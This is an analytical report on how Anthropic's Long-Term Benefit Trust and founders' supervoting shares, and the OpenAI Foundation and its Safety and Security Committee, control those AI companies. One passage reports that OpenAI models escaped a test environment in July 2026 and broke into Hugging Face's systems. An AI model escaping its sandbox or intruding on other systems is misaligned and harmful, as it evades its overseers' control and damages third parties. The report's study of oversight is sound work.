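The pledge has a mixed effect on the founders' incentives. If they supported a decision that lowered Anthropic's market value by $100 billion, they would together lose about $9 billion at their present stake, but less than $2 billion after fulfilling the pledge. It would then be easier for them to hold back a dangerous but profitable model, because they would give up less of their own money. They would also lose less from a careless acquisition or a failed product. In both cases, other shareholders would bear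 more than 98% of the loss.

At $83 a share, though, the 20% that each founder plans to keep would be worth about $4 billion, so each would still have reason to care about the share price.

### What ends the founders' vote

The Class F share ends once the Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. It has no fixed end date, so it would last 40 years if three founders stayed that long. How much stock the founders own and how well the company performs don't affect when it ends.

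When Class F ends, Class A holders will have the whole general vote and be able to elect three directors. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the filing. With seven directors, the groups would probably have two, two and three members. If one of the three general seats came up each year, shareholders would need three annual meetings to replace all three. Delaware law also protects directors on a staggered board from removal without cause during their terms, unless the charter provides otherwise.

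The Trust would still elect the other four, so it would have a board majority and no longer share power with a founders' bloc. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but doubts that it is suited to the role. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds and record are more relevant to that judgment than the voting rules are.

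The filing also allows for the Class T share to cease to exist. Shareholders could then elect the whole board, but the staggered terms would slow them down. Even a buyer with most of Class A would need to win at two annual meetings to get four of the seven seats. In the meantime, the existing directors could negotiate or look for other buyers. KSL links the arrangement to Anthropic's long-standing worry that AI could fall into authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands. It also notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards this century, because annual elections make directors more responsive on pay and strategy.

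Both objectives are reasonable, but the timing is hard on public shareholders. They cannot win a contested board election while Class F exists, and as soon as they can, the elections take longer. A defense that slows takeovers also works as well against a responsible investor who thinks the board has failed as it does against a hostile government's front company.

### Who can change or end the Trust's powers

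The Trust's power comes from two documents. The charter gives the Class T share the right to elect most of the directors. The trust agreement governs the trustees who vote that share and sets the rules for changing the arrangement. Opponents of the Trust could try to amend either document.

Amending the charter would be the harder route. loops read the version that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found no clause letting other shareholders override the Trust. One clause allowed Class T to convert into ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Delaware's separate class vote would also protect the Trust, as the only holder of Class T, because the law covers special rights such as the right to elect directors. The board, most of which the Trust elects, would have to propose the amendment. Under the September charter, then, the founders,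 employees and investors together could not have removed Class T's rights by amendment if the trustees objected.

By elimination, loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement. In early October, neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement might require the Trust to choose directors in a certain way.

The Trust's designers had described the override in general terms three years earlier. Morley and colleagues wrote that the supermajority of stockholders needed to act against the trustees would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust on terms nobody outside the company had seen, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything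 stockholders disliked. Another post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, relied on copies of the charter that its writer had obtained from the State of Delaware.

According to an automated fact check on the website Longterm Wiki, the older rules raised the threshold for stockholders generally to 85% after November 2024, with a separate requirement of 75% for the founders' voting common stock. The check found only a partial match between this claim and its source, so the figures are unconfirmed, but they fit the designers' description of a rising threshold.

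The October filing added two groups of voters, the Founder LLC and the holders of Class E. According to Popular AI, employees use their Class E shares to vote on "specified protections". On Mowshowitz's reading, these two groups can together overrule the Trust.

He would almost certainly be wrong if the old 85% threshold still applied to the general vote. Class F and the founders' own Class A shares supply about 57% of the vote. Reaching 85% would take another 28 percentage points, so employees would have to own about 56% of all Class A shares. Outside investors with about 30% of Class A could block the attempt.

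Mowshowitz is probably right in outline, though his reading makes much more sense if the new rules count the employees' votes separately. Class E has no economic value and votes only on limited matters, so its main purpose must be to require employees' consent to something, or to let them help bring it about. Changes to the Trust are an obvious candidate. The filing also provides for the loss of Class T, which suggests that Anthropic expects that the Trust's powers can be changed.

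The exact votes are less certain, because Mowshowitz's summary does not specify what majority of employees must agree, and the filing's cover does not list the matters on which Class E votes. The cover refers readers to two later sections, "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" and "Description of Capital Stock". Investors would need to check those sections, the final charter and the trust agreement to learn whether each employee has an equal vote, whether Class A holders must also approve, and whether the trustees can delay or refuse the change. They would also need to find out what an override would do, since ending the Trust's right to elect directors would be far more drastic than reversing one of its appointments.

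Under an 85% threshold, public shareholders could protect the Trust from the founders. If the votes of founders and employees suffice, public shareholders could neither protect the Trust nor remove it, and would have no formal role in a major change to Anthropic's governance.

How much an employee vote restrains the founders depends on the dispute. If the directors chosen by the trustees blocked a model because it had done badly in tests, and the founders wanted to end the Trust in response, the founders would have to persuade the people who had run those tests. Those employees could be a serious obstacle in a way that outside investors could not. But employees report to managers led by the founders, and employees who own stock gain when a profitable model is released. If staff thought the trustees were ignorant or overcautious, they might quickly side with the founders.

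### The company's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). The claim has some substance, because the founders started the company for its stated purpose and know far more about its models than a part-time trustee can. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Without those votes, a large investor could seek three board seats and use each annual meeting to campaign for faster releases.

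Class F also removes a reason for the founders to delay the charitable gifts they have pledged. If their power depended on how much stock they held, each gift would bring them closer to losing control.

Dividing control also means that one group's mistake does not have to become the company's decision, since a merger or charter amendment generally needs the votes of both the Trust's directors and the founders. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but they depend on others for much of their information. The founders have that information and billions of dollars at stake. Anthropic also says it wants "to preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as KSL reported. An AI developer has good reason to want this, since rules written in 2026 could work badly once its models are much more capable.

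But flexibility can weaken the Trust, which is useful in a crisis only if others expect it to survive. If founders and employees can end its powers, trustees must consider that possibility whenever they oppose both groups, and they may give way before anyone calls a vote. Outsiders who saw trustees seldom disagree with management could not tell whether the trustees had been persuaded or deterred.

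Popular AI objects that the structure concentrates authority over Claude in a small group, and that neither shareholders nor customers can overturn the group's judgments about safety and acceptable use. Wise (2026) also notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote Dario Amodei and the other six founders. Special voting stock is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to data Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic's version is stronger than most because the founders' votes do not fall as they sell or give away stock.

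The defense of this structure is that investors agreed to it. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve it in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, and buyers in the offering could read about it before investing. Consent is a good answer to investors who complain that they have too few votes, but a weaker one to people who own no stock and could be harmed by Anthropic's models. The Trust is supposed to protect those people, which is why loops argued that Anthropic should publish the trust and voting agreements whether or not securities law requires it.

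## Who chooses Anthropic's trustees, and how have they used their power?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee seats, and the trustees elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic. Their main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, so outsiders learn about the Trust mostly from which directors the trustees have chosen and when.

### The Trust as a legal body

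The Trust is a Delaware purpose trust with five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with a few narrow powers, to keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts. The voting trustees' duty resembles that of Anthropic's directors. Morley and colleagues wrote that trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who wanted Anthropic to give up commercial work entirely would have trouble reconciling that with the Trust's purpose, even if it made the company safer.

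A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to take neglectful trustees to court, so Delaware allows the trust agreement to name people who can enforce it. Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough percentage of the equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues gave neither the percentage nor the period. If the agreement still sets a minimum holding period, investors who bought in the November 2026 offering may not yet qualify.

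People whom Anthropic's models might harm cannot enforce the agreement. If the trustees left a board seat empty for years, or always elected whomever the chief executive suggested, only the company and its larger investors would be entitled to sue. Both would have more reason to sue trustees who put safety too far ahead of profit than to sue over failures like these.

The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions. In the September 2026 version, loops found, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of Anthropic's shares. On loops's reading of the charter, the Trust can block important decisions only through the directors it elects. If Anthropic planned to hand a powerful model to another company, the trustees could object, but their directors might still vote for the plan. The trustees could then remove a director, but they would lose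 that director's vote until they found a replacement, which has usually taken them months. Some press accounts describe a stronger power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the Trust as able to block important decisions.

### How trustees are chosen, paid and informed

Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then, the serving trustees have elected new ones for one-year terms. Before doing so, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Morley and colleagues described this duty but did not mention a company veto.

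They defended the one-year terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another often. Short terms also make it easy to drop a dissenter quietly, because if a trustee's colleagues decline to renew the appointment, outsiders see only that the term has ended.

On the cover of its October filing, Anthropic described the trustees as "financially disinterested". When announcing an appointment in July, Anthropic (2026) said they hold no equity in the company, and according to Lichtenberg they are not allowed to own its stock directly. If large index funds buy the stock, a trustee with an ordinary retirement account will still own some indirectly, but too little to matter much.

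Fees could matter more. Anthropic could pay trustees without giving them stock, and Morley and colleagues did not say whether it does. A trustee who relied on a fixed fee would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even though the fee would not rise with the share price.

The trustees also depend on Anthropic for much of their information. A separate agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, presumably including outside experts. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort far out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions are sensible, but Anthropic is the first to judge whether they apply, and the trustees cannot ask about problems they are unaware of.

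### The trustees since 2023

Anthropic has announced nine trustees. The table combines those announcements with AI Lab Watch's notes on early departures and the October line-up reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Serving, as chair |
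| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health nonprofit | 2023 | No longer a trustee |
| Zach Robinson | Executive at effective altruism nonprofits | 2023 | No longer a trustee |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | Left December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 2023 | Left April 2024 to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
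| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | Left August 2026 for an executive post at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | October 2026 | Serving |

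The Trust has often been short of members. Its membership fell to four in December 2023 and to three in April 2024, when Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". The first new trustee, Fontaine, joined 18 months after Matheny left.

From August to October 2026 the Trust again had only three members and two empty seats. One of the three, Bernanke, had joined in July. While those seats were empty, Anthropic amended its charter, asked its shareholders to approve the founders' controlling vote, and prepared its public filing. These were among the largest changes to its governance since the Trust began. Stubbs then filled one of the empty seats.

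Cuéllar's departure raises a different concern, that trustees might be lenient with a company that could later hire them. Seven months after joining the body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing public suggests that he had been lenient, and a former judge with long experience of international affairs is an obvious candidate for the job. But the other trustees now know that such a move is possible. Governments often make departing officials wait before working for a company they oversaw, and a similar rule for trustees would remove the doubt with little downside.

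### The directors the Trust has elected

The designers gave the Trust its board seats in stages, starting with one of five and rising to three. Under the timetable as of 2024, the Trust could fill a second seat from July and a third from November that year. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven seats and gave the Trust four.

| Director | Background | When the Trust could fill the seat | Joined | Position in October 2026 |
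|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data software company Confluent | 2023 | May 2024 | Resigned May 2026; seat still empty in early October |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | July 2024 | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | November 2024 | February 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |
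| Vas Narasimhan | Physician-scientist and chief executive of Novartis | When the board grew to seven | April 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |

The Trust took about ten months to fill its second seat and 15 months to fill its third. Directors it had chosen became a majority only when Narasimhan joined, 17 months after the timetable first allowed it. They lost that majority little more than a month later, when Kreps resigned in May 2026.

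Part of the delay may have an innocent explanation. Once Hastings had joined, the board had five members: two chosen by the Trust, the two Amodeis, and the investors' director, Yasmin Razavi. Adding a third Trust director to a five-seat board would have required one of the other three to leave. Anthropic instead enlarged the board, which gave the Trust its promised majority and let everyone stay, including both founders. But for more than a year, the Trust had less power in practice than it was due under the timetable.

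loops presumed that Kreps had resigned because of a conflict of interest. While his seat was empty, the board was evenly split between directors chosen by the Trust and by shareholders. A tied motion ordinarily fails, so the Trust's three directors could have stopped any proposal they all opposed, but the chief executive's tie-breaking vote would have let Dario Amodei carry most of them unless he had a conflict of interest.

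Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed, and the cover of the October filing does not mention a tie-breaking vote. Public shareholders would need to check the new charter to know whether that rule survived. The rule matters only when a director is absent, abstains or has left. According to the cover, the Trust has a majority of the board's "authorized members", which counts seats rather than the people in them. The Trust can therefore keep its full legal right and still lack a majority of the directors who vote.

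The directors the Trust has elected hold important posts. According to KSL, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director. But the founders still help choose directors. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a controlled company and Nasdaq does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee. Although the Trust was created to be independent of management, its power to elect most of the board has made it easier for a manager to help choose directors, at least for the seats the Trust does not fill.

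One of these directors' most important decisions was whether to support the founders' controlling vote. The board had to approve the plan before Anthropic put it to shareholders in September 2026, when the Trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats. Dario Amodei would have had an obvious conflict of interest, so he probably could not have broken a tie. Unless one of the three missed the vote, at least one of them must have supported the plan.

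They may have had good reasons, since the plan protected Anthropic from outside investors and left the Trust's four seats unchanged. But it also gave the founders control of the board seat that investors had held, which made the founders a stronger rival to the Trust. A director could have supported the plan out of honest judgment or because they were too deferential to refuse.

### The dispute over independence

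Critics have focused on how Anthropic chose the first trustees, the undisclosed terms for overriding them, and how few trustees have worked in AI safety. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks how AI developers handle safety, published the best-known criticism.

The first objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A company that picks its own overseers can pick agreeable ones, and because trustees elect their successors, the company's influence can continue after those overseers leave. Morley and colleagues replied that trustees would choose new members themselves. By October 2026, they had chosen three of the four serving trustees. But the company had chosen the fourth, Shah, who still chaired the Trust. When the Trust chose Fontaine, its only members were Shah and two other original trustees. Trustees must also consult Anthropic on every later appointment. When it announced Fontaine's and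 Cuéllar's appointments, Anthropic said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic".

The designers replied that stockholders needed the override as a failsafe against trustees who acted badly. Gioino (2026) stated the critics' view in her June title, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Wanting a failsafe is reasonable, particularly after what happened at OpenAI in 2023, but the designers' argument doesn't explain why the percentage had to be secret. The secrecy doesn't show whether the terms were weak or strong, because weak terms would have embarrassed Anthropic and strong ones might have worried investors who remembered OpenAI.

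The objection about the trustees' expertise has grown stronger. In 2023 they included Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, and Matheny, who had long worked on catastrophic risks from technology. Nobody with a comparable career in AI safety had joined by October 2026. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 explanation of the structure, listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields, as does the cover of the October filing. Yet the four serving trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, an economist and an astrophysicist. This is the best evidence for Mowshowitz's view that the Trust doesn't look like an AI safety body.

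Anthropic has justified each choice by the person's experience. When it appointed Bernanke, Daniela Amodei pointed to his work steering the world's largest economy through a crisis. She praised Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", according to Kahn. There is a good case for trustees like these, because their job is to choose directors and notice when management is fooling itself. That takes judgment and a willingness to be unpopular more than skill at testing models, and trustees can ask for expert help.

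The same argument applies to the directors. Anthropic noted that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Few executives know more about holding back a profitable product until the tests are finished. But none of the four directors the Trust has elected came from AI safety research. If the trustees also lack that background, both groups depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them which test results are alarming. Having at least one trustee or director who could interpret the results unaided would make it much harder for management to mislead the others, deliberately or by accident.

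Anthropic's October filing settled some of the dispute. It confirmed that the Trust now has the right to elect a majority of the board, which had previously only been promised. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that founders and employees together hold the override. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission gained control of the Trust's share. That addresses the concern about hostile buyers, but it relies on directors following a duty that courts rarely enforce.

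The filing's cover gives no evidence about whether the trustees would use their power against the founders. The trustees' expertise is a matter of judgment that no filing could settle, and nobody disputes that the company had a part in choosing the first trustees.

### What three quiet years can prove

No public account describes the trustees electing a director whom management opposed, or removing one over a disagreement. Matheny and Christiano both gave reasons for leaving that were unrelated to Anthropic's conduct. Outsiders would see the same record if Anthropic had captured the Trust, if the trustees were satisfied with the company, or if they raised objections privately and Anthropic acted on them. The last possibility is realistic, because trustees also advise the board and management, and Anthropic's safety policy provides for consulting the Trust about changes.

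Suppose an outsider initially thinks these three explanations are equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of staying quiet for three years is 100% for a captured trust, 90% for a satisfied one, and 80% for a privately effective one, since private pressure sometimes fails and becomes public. After three quiet years, the outsider should raise the chance of capture from 33% to 37%. Other numbers would give a different answer, but the outsider cannot learn much from silence when all three kinds of trust would usually be silent.

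The delays in filling seats are better evidence, though they don't prove capture either. Trustees who expected a serious conflict with management would want all their directors in place before it came. These trustees waited more than a year for a majority, then left Kreps's seat open while Anthropic prepared to list its shares, which suggests they saw no such conflict coming. They may have been right. They may also have been part-time volunteers or modestly paid advisers with demanding jobs elsewhere, who struggled to recruit directors who were qualified, free of conflicts, and willing to serve. Either way, a trust that takes months to fill a seat would be a poor defense if a dispute were over within a week.

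Outsiders would learn more from a director elected over the chief executive's objection, a trustee who resigned and explained why, or board minutes released in a lawsuit. The trustees can also now comment publicly on a regular basis, since Anthropic's 2026 *Public Benefit Report*, which Anthropic (2026) says it will publish every year, closes with two pages of commentary from the Trust. Because the company publishes the report and its president wrote the foreword, praise from the trustees there will be weak evidence that the Trust is independent. Specific criticism followed by a change in Anthropic's conduct would be much stronger evidence.

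## How does a nonprofit foundation control OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove all of OpenAI Group's directors through a class of stock that only the Foundation owns. On paper, it has more control than Anthropic's Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also make up the Group's entire board, so the Group's directors are a majority of the board that can replace them.

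### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI's mission since 2015 has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a "capped-profit" arm. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board also governed the for-profit arm, which is why it could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

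OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, hired an independent financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they pressed OpenAI, the company announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object.

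The restructuring abolished the profit cap. Every stockholder now has ordinary shares that rise in value with the company, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds a large block of them. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that this gave the nonprofit major resources before AGI arrives. He announced that it would initially commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by nonprofit lawyers and AI policy advocates, agrees that the Foundation can now spend money sooner, but points out that the cap would have limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful.

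The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain a significant number of additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If the number of shares stayed the same, OpenAI would have to be worth more than about $5 trillion for the Foundation to receive the additional shares. Below that, the Foundation gains from OpenAI's growth at the same rate as any other stockholder.

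### A quarter of the stock and every board seat

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group and the Foundation held 26%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These figures are now more than a year old, and new share sales have probably diluted the Foundation's stake to around 23%. OpenAI had reached a valuation of $852 billion by June 2026, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion at that valuation, but in September Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion.

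The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock, not the size of its investment, so dilution does not weaken its control. If OpenAI doubled its total shares by selling new ones, a 26% stake would shrink to 13%, but the Foundation would still appoint every director.

The Foundation can also block some decisions by the Group's directors. In a memorandum signed on 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) recorded that the Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to issue most new stock that carries a vote on directors, and to make charter changes that would particularly harm the Class N holder.

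Both attorneys general say the Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint directors, but neither uses that word for the power to remove them. The Group's charter may therefore let other stockholders remove directors too. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could not install their own candidates, but they might be able to remove a director who had cost them money.

The Foundation's board could also choose to give up control. Under the memorandum, the board decides whether to relinquish the Class N stock, and the Foundation keeps several of its rights only while it holds that stock.

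### What the attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI made 20 commitments to California and Delaware. The table shows those most relevant to control. It draws on California's memorandum, Delaware's account of its conditions, and Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two.

| Condition | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can remove them | Both attorneys general; the Foundation as stockholder | While the Foundation holds Class N stock |
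| The Group needs the Foundation's approval for major changes | Both attorneys general; the Foundation as stockholder | While the Foundation holds Class N stock |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Both attorneys general | No end date |
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Both attorneys general; the Foundation, through a contract with the Group | No end date |
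| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Both attorneys general | No end date |
| At least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the Group's board | Both attorneys general | From October 2026, with no end date |

California's conditions are easier to enforce than Delaware's because they are in a signed agreement. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. It sets no fine for a breach, so the attorney general would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Delaware's conditions accompany a statement of no objection, but state law lets the attorney general act on behalf of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

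People other than the two attorneys general have little power to enforce the conditions. California's memorandum applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so an employee, a future public shareholder or someone harmed by a model could complain to the attorney general but probably could not sue under it. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may be less interested in OpenAI. Cost should be less of an obstacle in California, where the Foundation must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review a major transaction.

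If the Foundation planned to give up its right to appoint directors, it would have to send California all the material facts at least 21 days before agreeing. The attorney general could use those three weeks to negotiate or go to court, though notice alone does not give the attorneys general a veto. Without the notice, the state might learn of the change only after OpenAI had made it, when it would be harder for a judge to reverse.

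California also gets information that the public does not. Senior executives of the Group must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. Neither side has disclosed what they discuss.

The condition on safety departs furthest from ordinary corporate law. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter replaces the usual duty to balance interests with a duty to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If a profitable model might help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic's directors must give the revenue some weight, but OpenAI's must ignore the financial effect on stockholders.

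Revenue can still influence the decision indirectly. A director might believe that OpenAI must earn enough to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that humanity will be worse off if it falls behind. The charter allows this argument because it concerns the mission. The rule would still bar directors from approving a release because stockholders want the money, and the board would have to explain how the release helps humanity.

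The rule's reach also depends on which decisions count as safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly defined the term. If the directors treated a launch date as an ordinary product decision, they could consider investors' interests.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman, the chief executive, as a member (OpenAI, 2024). By September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, had become chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, according to The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. The committee could already delay a release in 2024. The restructuring kept it within the nonprofit, and OpenAI promised the attorneys general that the committee would keep its powers.

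Under California's memorandum, the committee oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment. It can require changes, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model passes the company's risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the Group must also give the committee an effective right to approve the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can therefore overrule a release that management and the Group's board both support.

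Its power over training is less clear. The memorandum expressly mentions halting a release, but not a training run or the use of a model inside the company. The approval right might cover both, depending on how the contract defines a safety decision, but OpenAI had not published that contract by September 2026. Whether it covers them matters because a model can cause serious harm before its release, as one did that summer.

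In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain considers the incident foreseeable and rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The incident is good evidence that OpenAI's testing was unsafe, but it doesn't show that directors put profit ahead of the mission, because careless testing can have other causes. The critics also say they don't know whether the committee heard about earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

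The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had delayed other releases by asking for more information. Outsiders know less about any intervention by Anthropic's trustees. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. He also said nobody had pushed back, so the committee has not yet shown that it would prevail in a serious dispute.

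Its members work part time, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. When Taylor, the Foundation's chair, was asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain argues that this shows he does not see oversight as the Foundation's job. His answer may not show that, since a nonprofit can oversee safety without doing the research itself.

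Under the memorandum, the Group must supply the staff, technology and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what that includes, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the board has not insisted on getting them.

### Who sits on the two boards

According to OpenAI's announcements through September 2026, the Foundation has eleven directors and the Group has nine. The table includes the safety committee's membership as last announced by OpenAI.

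| Director | Background | Foundation board | Group board | Safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Technology executive | Chair | Chair | No |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general and former head of the National Security Agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
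| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive and lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist | Yes | Observer, no vote | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Yes | Observer, no vote | Yes |

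Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who have specialized in AI safety, are also the only two who do not serve on both boards. OpenAI recruited Kolter for his work on the safety and robustness of AI systems. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later served briefly as one of Anthropic's first trustees. Both can attend and speak at meetings of the Group's board but cannot vote.

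An advantage of Kolter and Christiano staying off the Group's board is that they never have to judge the safety of a commercial plan they have approved. The memorandum also guarantees the committee's chair the same information that the Group's directors receive. Christiano's observer position comes from an OpenAI Foundation announcement, and the memorandum does not protect it in the same way.

If the committee's other members have not changed, three of its five members also sit on the Group's board. Kolter and Christiano would need one of those three to vote with them to halt a release. To replace the Group's directors, they would need votes from at least four of the nine people who serve on both boards. Those people would be deciding whether to remove themselves or their colleagues.

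In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said his appointment neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices. He also holds a post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

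Christiano's appointment helped OpenAI meet its deadline for having a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. It clearly meets Delaware's version of the requirement, which calls for two such directors by October 2026. California's version requires at least one "current" director besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the Group's board. OpenAI had itself described a director who would "transition" to the Foundation. Nothing public suggests that California reads the condition that strictly, and Christiano is probably more independent than anyone OpenAI would have moved.

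The number of people who sit on both boards has grown from seven at the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation added Vélez and Vince to both boards in July 2026. They run companies that are OpenAI customers, and Not For Private Gain thinks this could create conflicts of interest. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the Group probably meets its promise to have a majority of independent directors. But the memorandum lets the Group's board decide who counts as independent.

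### Does the overlap defeat the purpose?

OpenAI has a reasonable case for sharing directors with the Foundation. It says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps its mission and commercial success advance together. A separate Foundation board would know less about the business and so, by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, would leave more of the real authority to management. OpenAI's board and management also clashed openly in 2023, and the company has good reason to avoid another such conflict.

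Critics reply that directors who sit on both boards will seldom act against a decision they have already made. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards "virtually identical" and described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* quoted Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, as hoping for a truly independent body with no pull toward profits. OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

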